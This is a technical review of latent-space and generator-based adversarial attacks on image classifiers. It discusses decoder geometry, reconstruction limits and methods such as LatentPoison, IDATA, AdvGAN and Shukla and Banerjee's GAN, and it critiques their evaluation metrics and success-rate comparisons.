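The gradient in step 3 comes from the chain rule. If $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix that gives the effect of each code number on each pixel value, then

$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L} = J^\top \nabla_x \mathcal{L}.$$

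Swain and colleagues treat the decoder and the classifier as a single classifier whose inputs are codes. Any gradient-based attack can then run on it unchanged, and they converted five: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the elastic-net attack. A κ of 5 still requires a lead of 5 logits, but the attacks now limit or minimise distances between codes.

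The shorter code gives the attacker fewer directions in which to move. In the earlier two-pixel example, the gradient was (3, 4), the output was 1 and the boundary was 0.2 away. If a decoder could change only the first pixel, the image would have to move by 1/3, or about 0.33, to reach the boundary.

### Equal steps in the code, unequal changes in the image

For a small change $\delta$ to the code, the image changes by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian. The singular values of $J$ measure how strongly the decoder stretches different directions. Suppose one direction has a singular value of 0.5 and another has 20. A step of 0.1 then changes the image by an L2 distance of about 0.05 in the first direction and 2 in the second. On a CIFAR-10 image, these are average changes of about 0.2 and 9 brightness levels.

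A limit on how far the code moves is a poor guide to how much the image changes. If two directions in latent space both reach the decision boundary after a pixel change of 2, the code might have to move by 4 in the first direction but only 0.1 in the second. An attack that looks for the shortest change to the code will choose the second, although the two resulting images are equally far from the original.

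Plain gradient steps favour the sensitive direction even more. If the loss rises equally fast in both image directions, the gradient with respect to the code is 40 times as large in the sensitive direction as in the other. Each unit of movement in the sensitive direction also changes the image 40 times as much, so the step moves the image 1,600 times as far that way. Sign-based steps avoid part of this effect because they change every number in the code by the same amount.

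These figures hold only near the starting code, since the Jacobian changes as the code moves. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) shows how much a small step in the worst direction can damage the decoded image. Its attacks use no classifier. They search for the most damaging change that keeps the new code within a small Euclidean distance of the old one, and they ruin the image despite that limit.

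### The reconstruction floor

Compressing an image $x$ into a latent code loses fine texture, so the decoded image $D(E(x))$ differs from $x$ even before an attack changes the code. An attack that outputs decoded images cannot get closer to the original than the closest image the decoder can produce, which limits its similarity scores. A pixel attack has no such limit, because a perturbation of zero gives back the original.

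Zheng corrects for the floor when scoring attacks. Let $S_M$ be the average SSIM between originals and their plain reconstructions, and $S$ the average SSIM after the attack. The loss of similarity is then

$$\Delta S = \frac{S_M - S}{S_M}.$$

The full score, the Similarity-Delta Measure, divides a logarithm of the accuracy that remains after the attack by $\Delta S$. For pixel attacks, $S_M$ is 1.

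This correction isolates the attack's effect, but it leaves out the reconstruction loss that a viewer also sees. If reconstruction lowers SSIM to 0.90 and a latent attack then lowers it to 0.81, $\Delta S$ is 0.10. A pixel attack with an SSIM of 0.90 also has a $\Delta S$ of 0.10. With equal accuracy, the two attacks score the same, even though the pixel attack's images are closer to the originals.

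*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* describes a way to remove the floor. The method decodes both the original code $z_s$ and the altered code $z$, and adds only the difference to the original image:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + D(z) - D(z_s).$$

If a pixel is 0.60 in the original, 0.55 in the reconstruction and 0.50 in the image decoded from the attacked code, ordinary decoding changes it by 0.10. With the formula above, the pixel becomes 0.55, a change of 0.05. If the code does not change, the formula returns the original exactly.

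The next table gives the average structural similarity between the original and adversarial images for three attacks on a classifier that labels faces by gender. All three use only the predicted label. HSJA searches in pixel space, Latent-HSJA runs the same kind of search in the latent space of a GAN, and Latent Geometric Chords uses the difference formula.

| Queries to the classifier | HSJA | Latent-HSJA | Latent Geometric Chords |
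|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.994 |
| 3,000 | 0.724 | 0.817 | 0.9996 |
| 5,000 | 0.780 | 0.821 | 0.9997 |
| 10,000 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.9998 |

Latent-HSJA starts well ahead of the pixel attack but hardly improves after 3,000 queries, as expected near a floor. The pixel attack eventually overtakes it. Latent Geometric Chords also uses a different generative model and search, so the formula may not explain all of its advantage. On LPIPS, Latent Geometric Chords was worse than Latent-HSJA after 1,000 queries (0.111 against 0.052) and better from 3,000 queries on.

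The formula adds the difference between two decoded images to a photograph. The decoder does not produce the resulting image, so the decoder no longer ensures that the image is realistic.

### The first latent attacks, 2017 and 2018

Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017), in *LatentPoison*, imagined an attacker who intercepts a code on its way from an encoder to a decoder. They trained a VAE on photographs of faces and learned a single change $\Delta z$ that, added to almost any code, turns a smiling face into an unsmiling one. The opposite change adds a smile. The attack minimises

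$$\text{BCE}(1 - y,\, \tilde{y}) + \lVert \Delta z\rVert_p,$$

where BCE is cross-entropy for two classes, $y$ the true label, $\tilde{y}$ the classifier's output for the decoded image and $p$ either 1 or 2. The second term discourages large changes to the code but sets no maximum.

The decoded faces gain or lose a smile, so the classifier's new label is correct and the images are not adversarial examples under the usual definition. Creswell and colleagues intended the faces to change, because they wanted to alter the message the receiver gets.

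Creswell and colleagues also wanted the classifier to be about as confident on altered faces as on unaltered ones, so that nobody would notice the tampering. With an L2 penalty, its average confidence was 0.98 for faces with an added smile and 0.79 for decoded faces that were already smiling, a difference that could reveal the attack. Shukla and Banerjee are probably referring to this comparison when they mention a bound on the class decision, but Creswell and colleagues use it to evaluate the finished attack, not to constrain the search.

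Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, turned the search into a minimum-norm problem on codes. They trained a GAN and a separate inverter $I$ that maps images to codes, and defined the adversarial code as

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \lVert z - I(x)\rVert \quad \text{such that } f(D(z)) \neq f(x).$$

The search uses no gradients. It draws 5,000 random codes close to $I(x)$, decodes them and checks the classifier's labels. If none changes the label, it widens the search range by 0.01 and tries again. Once one or more codes change the label, it keeps the one nearest to $I(x)$. Reaching a radius of 1 would take 100 rounds and 500,000 queries, so the paper also introduces a coarse-to-fine version that is about four times as fast.

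This attack minimises a distance but sets no fixed limit on changes to the pixels or the latent code. Its weakness is that the changes may alter the image's true label. In one test, the changes used to make a classifier label a church as a tower included sharpening the roof, narrowing the building and turning a tree into a tower, so a person might agree with some of the new labels. The classifier in that test was also only 71.3% accurate.

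In 2018, Song and colleagues constructed adversarial examples from scratch, using a generator that takes the desired class as an input. *Adversarial Examples by Perturbing High-level Features in Intermediate Decoder Layers*, by Čermák and Adam, describes this work. The attack has no original image from which to measure a pixel budget, but it can still limit how far the latent code moves from its random starting point. The true label depends on whether the generator produced an image of the requested class, which only people can judge.

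### Minimising the distance to the reconstruction

Čermák and Adam's own attack, published in 2022, changes the values at an intermediate layer of the decoder. They split the decoder into a first part $D_1$ and a second part $D_2$, and add the perturbation $p$ between them:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \text{distance}(x', x_0) \quad \text{with } x' = D_2(D_1(z_0) + p),$$

on condition that the classifier mislabels $x'$. If $D_1$ does nothing, this is an attack on the code. If $D_1$ is the whole decoder, it is a pixel attack. The layers between give a gradual transition. In their pictures of a bird, a perturbation at the first layer changed the colour of the chest, the beak and the background, while one at the third layer amounted almost to pixel noise. They used the second layer for their ImageNet attacks.

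The search starts from an image that already has the wrong label. To make a classifier call a dog "broccoli", it starts from a picture of broccoli and steps towards the dog. If a step changes the label to "dog", the program halves the step until the label is "broccoli" again. Every image it keeps is adversarial, so the attack always succeeds, and only the distance between the final image and the dog is informative. Some broccoli texture remains in the dog's fur at the end.

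The latent-space attack is a minimum-norm attack, so it needs no pixel budget ε. However, $x_0$ is the reconstruction of the photograph, not the photograph itself, so the reported distances don't include the difference between the two. In the MNIST tests, the decoder generated the clean digits itself.

On an ordinary MNIST network, the decoder attack needed L2 distances 67% longer than Carlini-Wagner's when targeted and 95% longer when untargeted. On two networks trained to resist attacks, its distances were only 18% to 32% longer. This may be because robust networks also force the pixel attack to make the kind of structural change that a decoder can express.

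Čermák and Adam also minimised the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one picture into the other. Moving a stroke by one pixel changes this distance only slightly. The version that minimised it scored 0.12 in the targeted test on the ordinary network, against 2.76 for Carlini-Wagner, though an attack usually does well on the measure it optimises. The decoder attack that minimised L2 also scored a lower Wasserstein distance than Carlini-Wagner on the ordinary network (1.83), but a higher one on both robust networks, so working through a decoder evidently doesn't guarantee a small structural change.

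### A bound on the code

Swain and colleagues give the plainest replacement for ε, which is another ε:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathcal{L}\big(f(D(z + \delta_z)),\, y\big) \quad \text{with } \lVert\delta_z\rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon.$$

If ε is 0.1, each of the 256 numbers in a CIFAR-10 code can change by up to 0.1, so the code can move by as much as 1.6 in L2. How much this changes the image depends on the decoder's Jacobian. The attack is margin-free in pixels, but it still has a fixed budget in latent space, and its ε has no meaning for a different autoencoder.

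Bounding the change to the code also does not guarantee that the image keeps its true label. Swain and colleagues acknowledge that latent attacks often produce "invalid" examples, which look to a person like the class the classifier now predicts. They propose training the encoder to classify images as well as compress them, which pushes the codes of different classes apart and leaves more room to move within each class. They describe this code as having one number per class, but their MNIST model used 100 numbers for ten classes. They used a different extra loss for CIFAR-10 and none for traffic signs, and they did not ask people to label the resulting images, so it is unclear how well the remedy works.

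DeepFool, run on latent codes, also reportedly lowered the accuracy of five robust CIFAR-10 networks further than AutoAttack did. Four networks had accuracies of 54% to 67%, compared with 65% to 71% under AutoAttack. The fifth had 9%, compared with 63%. The lower accuracy is not evidence that the latent attack is stronger, because only AutoAttack had to stay within a pixel budget. Reconstructing the images from their codes may also cause some of the errors, even without an attack.

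### Latent Magic and the missing limit

Zheng's *Latent Magic* comes closest to an attack without any stated limit. Its formula maximises the classifier's loss over the code of Stable Diffusion's VAE, with no penalty and no bound on the code:

$$z' = \arg\max_{z'}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(D(z'))\big).$$

Without a pixel budget, the attack's formula allows any image the decoder can produce, including one of a different object. In practice, the search starts at the original image's latent code and takes a finite number of steps, so the size and number of steps limit how far the search can go and act as an implicit budget.

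Zheng argues that people tolerate changes of meaning better than noise. His example is an altered cat with a strange paw and no mouth, which a viewer would still call a cat. In another example, one pixel value changes by 0.82, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, and he describes the difference as almost imperceptible. On that scale, the change is about 26 times what an L-infinity budget of 8/255 would allow. Part of the difference may come from the VAE's reconstruction, since shifting an edge slightly can change one pixel a lot.

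### A few diffusion steps and low frequencies

The more noise an attacker adds to an image's latent code, the more of the image the diffusion model redraws. With little noise, most of the original structure survives and the denoising network fills in only details. The number of denoising steps therefore loosely limits how much the image changes. When Zheng ran another attack with five denoising steps, it replaced a vegetable in the middle of the picture and removed a watermark.

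*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines this limit with three others. Its attack encodes the image with Stable Diffusion's VAE, moves the code 20 steps into a 50-step noise process, perturbs it there, removes the noise and decodes the result.

The attack can change only the low frequencies of the noisy code, which hold its broad pattern. A wavelet transform splits each block of four neighbouring values $a, b, c, d$ into one low-frequency number, $(a+b+c+d)/2$, and three numbers that describe the differences between the values. The attack changes only the low-frequency number. Adding 0.2 to that number raises all four values by 0.1, so the attack can raise or lower the whole block but cannot add a fine pattern inside it.

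The loss includes a penalty of twice the LPIPS distance from the clean image. Pan and colleagues also chose step 20 because it gave the best transfer among settings with an average LPIPS of at most 0.14, a limit that step 24 exceeded. The limit is a perceptual budget that they applied when choosing the settings instead of during each attack.

The step size also limits the attack, although the paper does not present it as a limit. The attack takes 20 steps and changes each low-frequency number by 0.01 per step. These numbers start at zero, so none can change by more than 0.2, and no value in the code can change by more than 0.1. IDATA therefore has an L-infinity bound on the noisy code, even though it has no pixel budget.

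The attack needs the gradient through all 20 denoising steps, and storing every intermediate code takes a lot of memory. Pan and colleagues keep two copies of the code and use each to compute the change to the other. Suppose the copies are $A$ and $B$, and a step replaces $B$ with $B + h(A)$. The step leaves $A$ unchanged, so the program can recompute $h(A)$ and subtract it to recover $B$ exactly. This lets it rebuild the intermediate codes when it needs them instead of storing them.

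The table gives the effect of each part on average attack success, LPIPS and peak memory.

| Version | Success | LPIPS | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 67.1% | 0.162 | 37.9 GB |
| Low frequencies only | 64.4% | 0.143 | 37.9 GB |
| Coupled copies only | 67.3% | 0.159 | 13.1 GB |
| Both | 65.0% | 0.138 | 13.1 GB |

The restriction to low frequencies behaves like a smaller ε. It makes the images more similar to the originals and lowers the success rate by two to three points. The coupled copies save memory and have little effect on similarity or success rate.

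With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, IDATA fooled ten other classifiers 62.7% of the time on average, compared with 55.6% to 60.9% for four earlier diffusion attacks. Those classifiers mislabel about 11% of the clean images, so the rate among images they classified correctly before the attack is closer to 58%.

### A learned distribution in place of distance

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, replace distance with probability. They draw adversarial images from

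$$p_{\text{adv}}(x') \propto p_{\text{vic}}(x')\; p_{\text{dis}}(x'),$$

where $p_{\text{vic}}$ is high for images that the classifier assigns to the target class and $p_{\text{dis}}$ is high for images that resemble the original. With $p_{\text{vic}} \propto e^{-c f(x')}$ and $p_{\text{dis}} \propto e^{-\text{distance}}$, the most probable image is the one that minimises distance plus $c \cdot f$, which is the Carlini-Wagner objective. A squared L2 distance makes $p_{\text{dis}}$ a normal distribution around the original, and an L1 distance makes it a Laplace distribution.

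$p_{\text{dis}}$ need not come from a norm. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues train a diffusion model on pictures of one subject, such as a particular corgi, and use the model's distribution as $p_{\text{dis}}$. They start with a handful of photographs and generate more with new poses and backgrounds. An image then counts as close if it plausibly shows the same dog, however many pixels differ.

Suppose an ordinary photograph of the dog has a weight of 0.6 under $p_{\text{dis}}$ and 0.01 under $p_{\text{vic}}$. A picture of the same dog in an unusual setting has weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and a picture of the target class has weights of 0.001 and 0.9. The products are 0.006, 0.06 and 0.0009, so if these were the only candidates, the attack would choose the second picture about 90% of the time.

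They prove that a broader distribution makes the attack easier under one condition. Let $p_{\text{dis}} \propto e^{-\beta\, d(x')}$, where $d$ is the distance from the centre of the concept and a smaller β means a broader distribution. The divergence of $p_{\text{dis}}$ from $p_{\text{vic}}$ changes with β at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\beta}\, \text{KL}(p_{\text{vic}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{dis}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{vic}}[d] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{dis}}[d].$$

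If images that fool the classifier are on average farther from the centre than images of the concept, the right side is positive, and lowering β brings the two distributions together. A lower β loosens the definition of "close", which leaves more room for adversarial images, as a larger ε does.

The attack has no hard limit on changes to pixels or latent codes. The training images and the weight $c$ determine how far an image can stray, and an image outside the learned distribution is unlikely but still possible. To reduce the risk of losing the original subject, one version draws several samples, prefers those for which the classifier ranks the target class highest, and breaks ties by choosing the lowest target probability. Raising κ has the opposite effect because it favours more confident errors.

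### Searching with labels alone

Latent Geometric Chords needs neither gradients nor scores. The untargeted version moves the latent code in a random direction until the predicted label changes, then finds the decision boundary by binary search. There it tries small random changes to the code and averages them, adding those that give a wrong label and subtracting the others. The average is roughly perpendicular to the boundary.

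The method then searches along a semicircle from the original code to the current boundary point. Every point on this curve is at least as close to the original code as the boundary point is. If the boundary point is 4 away, a point on the curve that lies 60 degrees off the straight line from the original code to the boundary point is 4 cos 60° = 2 away. Each round therefore shortens the change to the code or leaves it the same, but the image can still move farther from the original because the decoder stretches distances unevenly.

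Searching a shorter latent code helps most when a search in pixels would make little progress. CGBA uses the same semicircular search as the latent attack, but in pixels. After 10,000 queries in targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the average L2 distance was 12.8 for the latent attack and 77.9 for CGBA. In untargeted attacks on a vision transformer, CGBA had the shorter distance (1.7 against 3.1), but the latent attack had the better LPIPS (0.010 against 0.019).

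The paper attributes part of this efficiency to a larger search space, arguing that the set of differences between two decoded images can have up to twice as many dimensions as the latent code. The proof gives only an upper limit, and it lets both codes vary. In an actual attack the original code is fixed, so the set of differences has no more dimensions than the code.

The search sets no limit on how much the pixels or the latent code can change, but the tests of success rate count an untargeted image only if its SSIM is at least 0.99 or, in a separate test, its LPIPS is at most 0.05. For targeted attacks, the limits are 0.75 for SSIM and 0.3 for LPIPS. An attacker could run the search without choosing any of these limits, but the reported success rates depend on them as much as a pixel attack's success rate depends on ε.

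## A GAN attack presented as margin-free: Shukla and Banerjee

Most of the latent attacks described so far search for a new code for every image. Shukla and Banerjee instead train a generator once, and it then turns each new image into an adversarial one in a single pass. They presented the method in 2023 at a workshop of CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and reported average success rates between 86% and 99% without a pixel budget. However, they trained the generator together with the classifier it has to fool, so these rates are not directly comparable to those of other attacks.

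### Two networks with a shared aim

The generator $G$ is an autoencoder built from the parts of DCGAN, a standard design for image-generating networks. The discriminator $D$ is a ResNet-18 with one output per class, like any classifier. It has no output for "real" or "generated", whereas the discriminator in an ordinary GAN outputs only the probability that an image is real.

Let $\tilde{x} = G(x)$ be the generated image, $y$ the true label, τ the target label and CE the cross-entropy. The two losses, averaged over a batch, are

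$$\mathcal{L}_D = 0.5\,\text{CE}(D(x), y) + 0.5\,\text{CE}(D(\tilde{x}), \tau),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_G = 0.1\,\text{CE}(D(\tilde{x}), \tau) + 0.9\,L_1(x, \tilde{x}),$$

where $L_1$ is the absolute difference between the images, pixel by pixel. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of 100 images and run them through the generator.
2. Compute the discriminator's cross-entropy on the originals, using their true labels, and on the generated images, using the target label.
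3. Update the discriminator to reduce $\mathcal{L}_D$.
4. Update the generator to reduce $\mathcal{L}_G$.

The discriminator trained slowly, so Shukla and Banerjee updated it several times for each generator update. They used cross-validation to select the model with the highest attack success.

The term $\text{CE}(D(\tilde{x}), \tau)$ appears in both losses with the same sign, so both fall when the discriminator gives a generated image the target label. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator's loss rises when the generator fools it. Here the conflict is within the discriminator's task, since it must give $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ different labels although they look alike.

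Training changes the generator's weights until ordinary encoding and decoding produces an adversarial image. No step adds a perturbation to a latent code, so Shukla and Banerjee describe the change to the features as implicit. The trained generator has a speed advantage over the Carlini-Wagner attack because it needs one pass per image and no gradients, while Carlini-Wagner can take up to 90,000 gradient steps. But each training run handles only one target, so an attacker who wants a choice of ten targets has to train ten pairs of networks.

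### A fixed wrong label for each class

For the untargeted version, Shukla and Banerjee replace τ with $c^* - y$, where $c^*$ is the highest class number. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, a generated image of class 0 gets the label 9, one of class 1 gets 8, and so on. On CIFAR-10, this pairs cats (3) with frogs (6) and dogs (5) with deer (4). The rule needs an even number of classes, because with eleven, class 5 would get its own label (10 − 5 = 5).

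The training is therefore targeted, and the target depends on the true class. DeepFool would move an image of a cat towards the nearest class, perhaps "dog", but this generator is trained to move it towards "frog". However, the success rate counts any wrong label, and the paper doesn't report how many of the wrong labels were the intended ones. On CIFAR-10, the success rate ranged from 34.9% for cats to 100% for cars and trucks.

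### The convex-hull baseline

For comparison, Shukla and Banerjee built a second latent attack, based on convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them.

The baseline has a ResNet-18 encoder, a small decoder and a layer that classifies the code. Its training loss weights reconstruction and classification error equally. After training, the researchers encoded all the training images and built one hull per class. An untargeted attack moves a test image's code towards the nearest face of its own class's hull, and a targeted attack moves it towards the centre of the target class's hull. After each step, the attack decodes the code and classifies the resulting image, and stops when the label changes or the steps run out.

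This gives the attack a simple geometric interpretation. Each class occupies a region, and an adversarial example follows a path that researchers can plot, out of one region towards another. This interpretation applies directly only to the baseline, because the GAN's training doesn't use a hull.

The baseline is also weak. Codes had 8 numbers for MNIST and 32 for CIFAR-10, and computing hulls in that many dimensions was infeasible, so the researchers projected the codes onto the two directions in which they varied most. They moved the point in this plane and converted it back to a full code, but the conversion cannot recover what the projection removed. For example, if the two directions were the first two numbers of a CIFAR-10 code, the other 30 would have the same values for every image. This loss probably explains much of the poor image quality on CIFAR-10, where the SSIM between original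 and generated images was only about 1%.

### Success rates

The table gives the average results for both methods. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in ten classes, and Stanford Dogs contains photographs of 120 breeds. On CIFAR-100 and Stanford Dogs, the researchers used ten randomly chosen target classes.

| Test | GAN: clean accuracy | GAN: success | Baseline: clean accuracy | Baseline: success |
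|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, targeted | 88.80% | 92.86% | 98.88% | 32.06% |
| MNIST, untargeted | 86.18% | 90.83% | 98.88% | 49.40% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 71.70% | 85.74% | 93.66% | 15.64% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 80.20% | 87.51% | 93.66% | 91.60% |
| Fashion-MNIST, targeted | 89.83% | 93.66% | not run | not run |
| CIFAR-100, targeted | 54.28% | 93.78% | not run | not run |
| Stanford Dogs, targeted | 20.29% | 98.94% | not run | not run |

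A few of the printed averages don't match the results for individual classes, but the differences don't affect the comparison. For targeted attacks on MNIST, the class results average 93.8% for the GAN and 39.4% for the baseline.

The baseline did better only in the untargeted CIFAR-10 test, and Shukla and Banerjee reasonably dismiss that result. The pictures had an SSIM near zero and no longer showed the original objects, so the wrong labels are not evidence of a successful attack. The targeted results support this. The baseline succeeded on 97.5% of images when the target was "cat" and on none for six of the other targets, so its classifier apparently labelled most of the degraded pictures "cat" whatever the target.

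### Similarity and the comparison with pixel attacks

Shukla and Banerjee report SSIM and PSNR for the GAN only on MNIST. Images from untargeted attacks had an SSIM of 0.85 and a PSNR of 21.7 dB, and those from targeted attacks had 0.78 and 17.1 dB. They give no scores for an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct the images, so some of the difference from the originals may come from reconstruction rather than the attack.

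They also report average L2 changes of 0.079 on MNIST and 0.016 on CIFAR-10. These are probably root-mean-square changes per pixel value rather than full L2 norms, a convention that *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) also uses. In the discriminator's feature space, the changes were 2.559 on MNIST and 0.519 on CIFAR-10.

The next table compares the classifier's accuracy under the untargeted GAN attack, the fast gradient sign method, and projected gradient descent. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The smaller budget is 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10, and the larger is twice that.

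| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, smaller budget | 75.9% | 56.5% |
| Fast gradient sign, larger budget | 17.6% | 50.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, smaller budget | 69.4% | 5.7% |
| Projected gradient descent, larger budget | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| Shukla and Banerjee | 9.1% | 12.4% |

Shukla and Banerjee conclude that their method outperforms the fast gradient sign method and is comparable to projected gradient descent. But on both datasets, accuracy was lower under projected gradient descent at its larger budget than under their method. On CIFAR-10, it was also lower at the smaller budget, which limits the change in each pixel value to about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255.

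The attacks were also tested on different classifiers. The figures for the two pixel attacks match those in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, which come from separately trained classifiers with clean accuracies of 98.58% on MNIST and 93.34% on CIFAR-10. The classifiers used to test the GAN attack had clean accuracies of 86.18% and 80.20% on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the GAN attack reduced accuracy by 85% relative to clean accuracy, while projected gradient descent reduced it by 94% at the smaller budget and 99.9% at the larger one.

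### The classifier learns to give the target label

A more serious problem affects all the GAN's success rates. An attack normally has to fool a classifier that the attacker cannot change. In this method, half of the discriminator's loss trains it to give generated images the target label, and the success rate then measures how often it does.

Suppose the generator copies each image and slightly brightens one corner pixel. An ordinary classifier would ignore the pixel, but the discriminator could learn to assign the label τ to any image that has it. The attack would then succeed every time with almost no change to the image. The generator doesn't need to add a mark, because an autoencoder usually blurs its output a little and the discriminator could learn to recognise the blur.

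The reported results cannot rule out that the trained networks relied on a signal this simple, because the paper includes no test on a separately trained classifier. The baseline's ResNet-18, which was trained without the GAN's images, was already available for such a test. There is no evidence that the networks did rely on such a signal, and the rather low PSNR on MNIST suggests larger changes.

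This also makes the comparison with the baseline uneven, because the convex-hull attack has to change the decision of a classifier with fixed weights, while the GAN's classifier adapts to the generator throughout training.

In *LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021) train a classifier and an image-altering network together in much the same way, with the same equal weights, and call the result a backdoor, an attack on the training process. "Backdoor" describes Shukla and Banerjee's experiments better than "adversarial example" does, because they tested the attack on a model whose training the attacker controls.

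As further evidence, Shukla and Banerjee show maps of the image regions that most influence the discriminator, which differ between original and generated images. They also plot the discriminator's features in two dimensions for nine MNIST images of a "4" altered towards "9", and the originals and altered versions form separate clusters. Both results are expected from a network trained to label original and generated images differently, so they don't show that an ordinary classifier would separate them.

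### The loss of clean accuracy

Training the discriminator on both tasks also made it worse at classifying unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the baseline's classifier was 93.66% accurate, while the GAN's averaged 71.70% in the targeted tests and 80.20% in the untargeted one.

The loss function may explain the drop in clean accuracy. If the generator returned every image unchanged, the discriminator would receive the same picture with the label $y$ half the time and τ the other half. Its best response would be to give each label a probability of 0.5, and its clean accuracy would be about 50%. As generated images become harder to tell from originals, the discriminator gets closer to this case and may also put originals in the target class. With 6 as the target on MNIST, the attack succeeded on 98.44% of images, but clean accuracy was only 54.14%. Selecting models by attack success rather than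 by accuracy on both tasks may have made the drop worse. The drop is avoidable, since Doan and colleagues kept clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 94% by training the classifier further after the joint stage.

Clean accuracy was lowest on Stanford Dogs, at 20.29%, and Shukla and Banerjee suspect that this low accuracy explains the surprisingly high attack success rate of 98.94%. Existing errors alone would not explain that rate in a targeted test, because with 120 breeds they would rarely match the target by chance. More likely, recognising generated images was much easier for the discriminator than telling 120 breeds apart, so it learned mainly the first task, which is the one counted as attack success.

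### What takes the place of epsilon and kappa

The generator's loss gives 90% of its weight to a penalty on pixel changes, which partly serves the purpose of ε by limiting their size. How much change the penalty allows depends on how much the change improves the attack.

Suppose $L_1$ is the average change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the target's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cross-entropy by 0.59 and the generator's loss by 0.059. This reduction offsets an increase in the average change of up to 0.059/0.9 = 0.065, or about 17 brightness levels. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 offsets an increase of about 2.7 levels, and going from 0.99 to 0.999 offsets about 0.3.

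Without ε, the attacker doesn't have to choose a limit in advance, and a generator trained with a penalty can change difficult images more than easy ones. But the attacker has to choose the weights and has no guarantee about how much any single image will change. Shukla and Banerjee report results for only one pair of weights, so the effect of this choice on success and similarity is unknown.

Unlike a loss with a confidence margin κ, cross-entropy never becomes flat, so a larger lead keeps lowering the total loss until the pixel penalty outweighs the gain. The results are therefore not zero-confidence examples. The paper doesn't report the size of the lead, which would be hard to interpret anyway because the discriminator's boundary moved during training to put the generated images on the target's side.

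### AdvGAN: a generator trained against a given classifier

A generator can have the same speed without changing the classifier. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced AdvGAN, which uses three networks. The generator produces a perturbation $G(x)$, a discriminator judges whether $x + G(x)$ looks real, and the classifier under attack keeps its weights fixed. The generator's loss is

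$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\max(0,\, \lVert G(x)\rVert_2 - c).$$

The first term is Carlini and Wagner's loss with κ = 0, the second rewards realistic images, and the third penalises only perturbations longer than $c$. Here $c$ is a length, not the weight in the Carlini-Wagner attack. Xiao and colleagues also enforced L-infinity budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 in their tests, so AdvGAN is not margin-free.

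Once trained, the generator made 1,000 adversarial images in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and over three hours for an optimisation-based attack. Including the separate discriminator's term raised AdvGAN's success rate on MNIST from 91.1% to 98.3%. In a test with 100 ImageNet-style photographs and a budget of 0.01, all the attacks succeeded, and people shown an original and its altered copy chose the copy as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

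Xiao and colleagues also trained a classifier alongside the generator, but theirs was a local copy of the target classifier, which their black-box attack could only query. At each stage they updated the generator against the copy, sent the generated images to the target and trained the copy on the target's outputs. The copy therefore learned how the target responds to the attack, whereas Shukla and Banerjee's discriminator learns whatever label the attacker wants. Xiao and colleagues also measured success on the target itself, and against a ResNet on CIFAR-10 their method succeeded on 78.5% of images. When they trained the copy only on unaltered images and then left it fixed, success fell to 10.3%, so a generator can do well against the network it was trained on and still fail against a similar one.

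*AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019), the successor to AdvGAN, comes closer to a latent-space attack. It takes features from the last convolutional layer of the classifier under attack, adds random noise, and trains a generator to turn them into an adversarial image. The paper defines the attack with a limit of ε, but the loss only penalises the L2 distance, so training doesn't enforce a fixed limit, just as in Shukla and Banerjee's method.

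The attack succeeded against fixed classifiers without defences on 98.4% of MNIST images, and on 97.2% and 99.92% of CIFAR-10 images for two networks, so removing the pixel budget doesn't require training the classifier to accept the attack. Transfer was less reliable. It succeeded 20% of the time between two MNIST networks, and 48% or 89% of the time between the two CIFAR-10 networks, depending on the direction.

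### ATGAN: an attack tested on networks it had never used

Shukla and Banerjee compare their untargeted results with those of a method they call ATGAN, which reached at most 81.78% on MNIST and 87.99% on CIFAR-10, against their own 90.83% and 87.51%. The method comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Generating adversarial examples without specifying a target model*, who call it AWTM. (AT-GAN, by Wang, He and colleagues (2019), is a different method that generates adversarial images directly from noise.)

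Yang and colleagues wanted to attack a classifier without querying it. Their encoder turns an image into a code of 100 numbers for MNIST or 4,096 for CIFAR-10, and a generator decodes it into an adversarial image. The generator is trained to fool a classifier that randomly switches between alternative layers, which keeps the generator from adapting to a single decision boundary. The loss also penalizes the L2 distance from the original image but sets no fixed budget.

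They then made one set of images per dataset and tested it on three separately trained classifiers:

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected network | 82.80% | 81.78% |
| MNIST | LeNet | 96.28% | 77.77% |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 99.22% | 38.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 82.54% | 87.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 85.09% | 75.15% |
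| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 89.22% | 76.35% |

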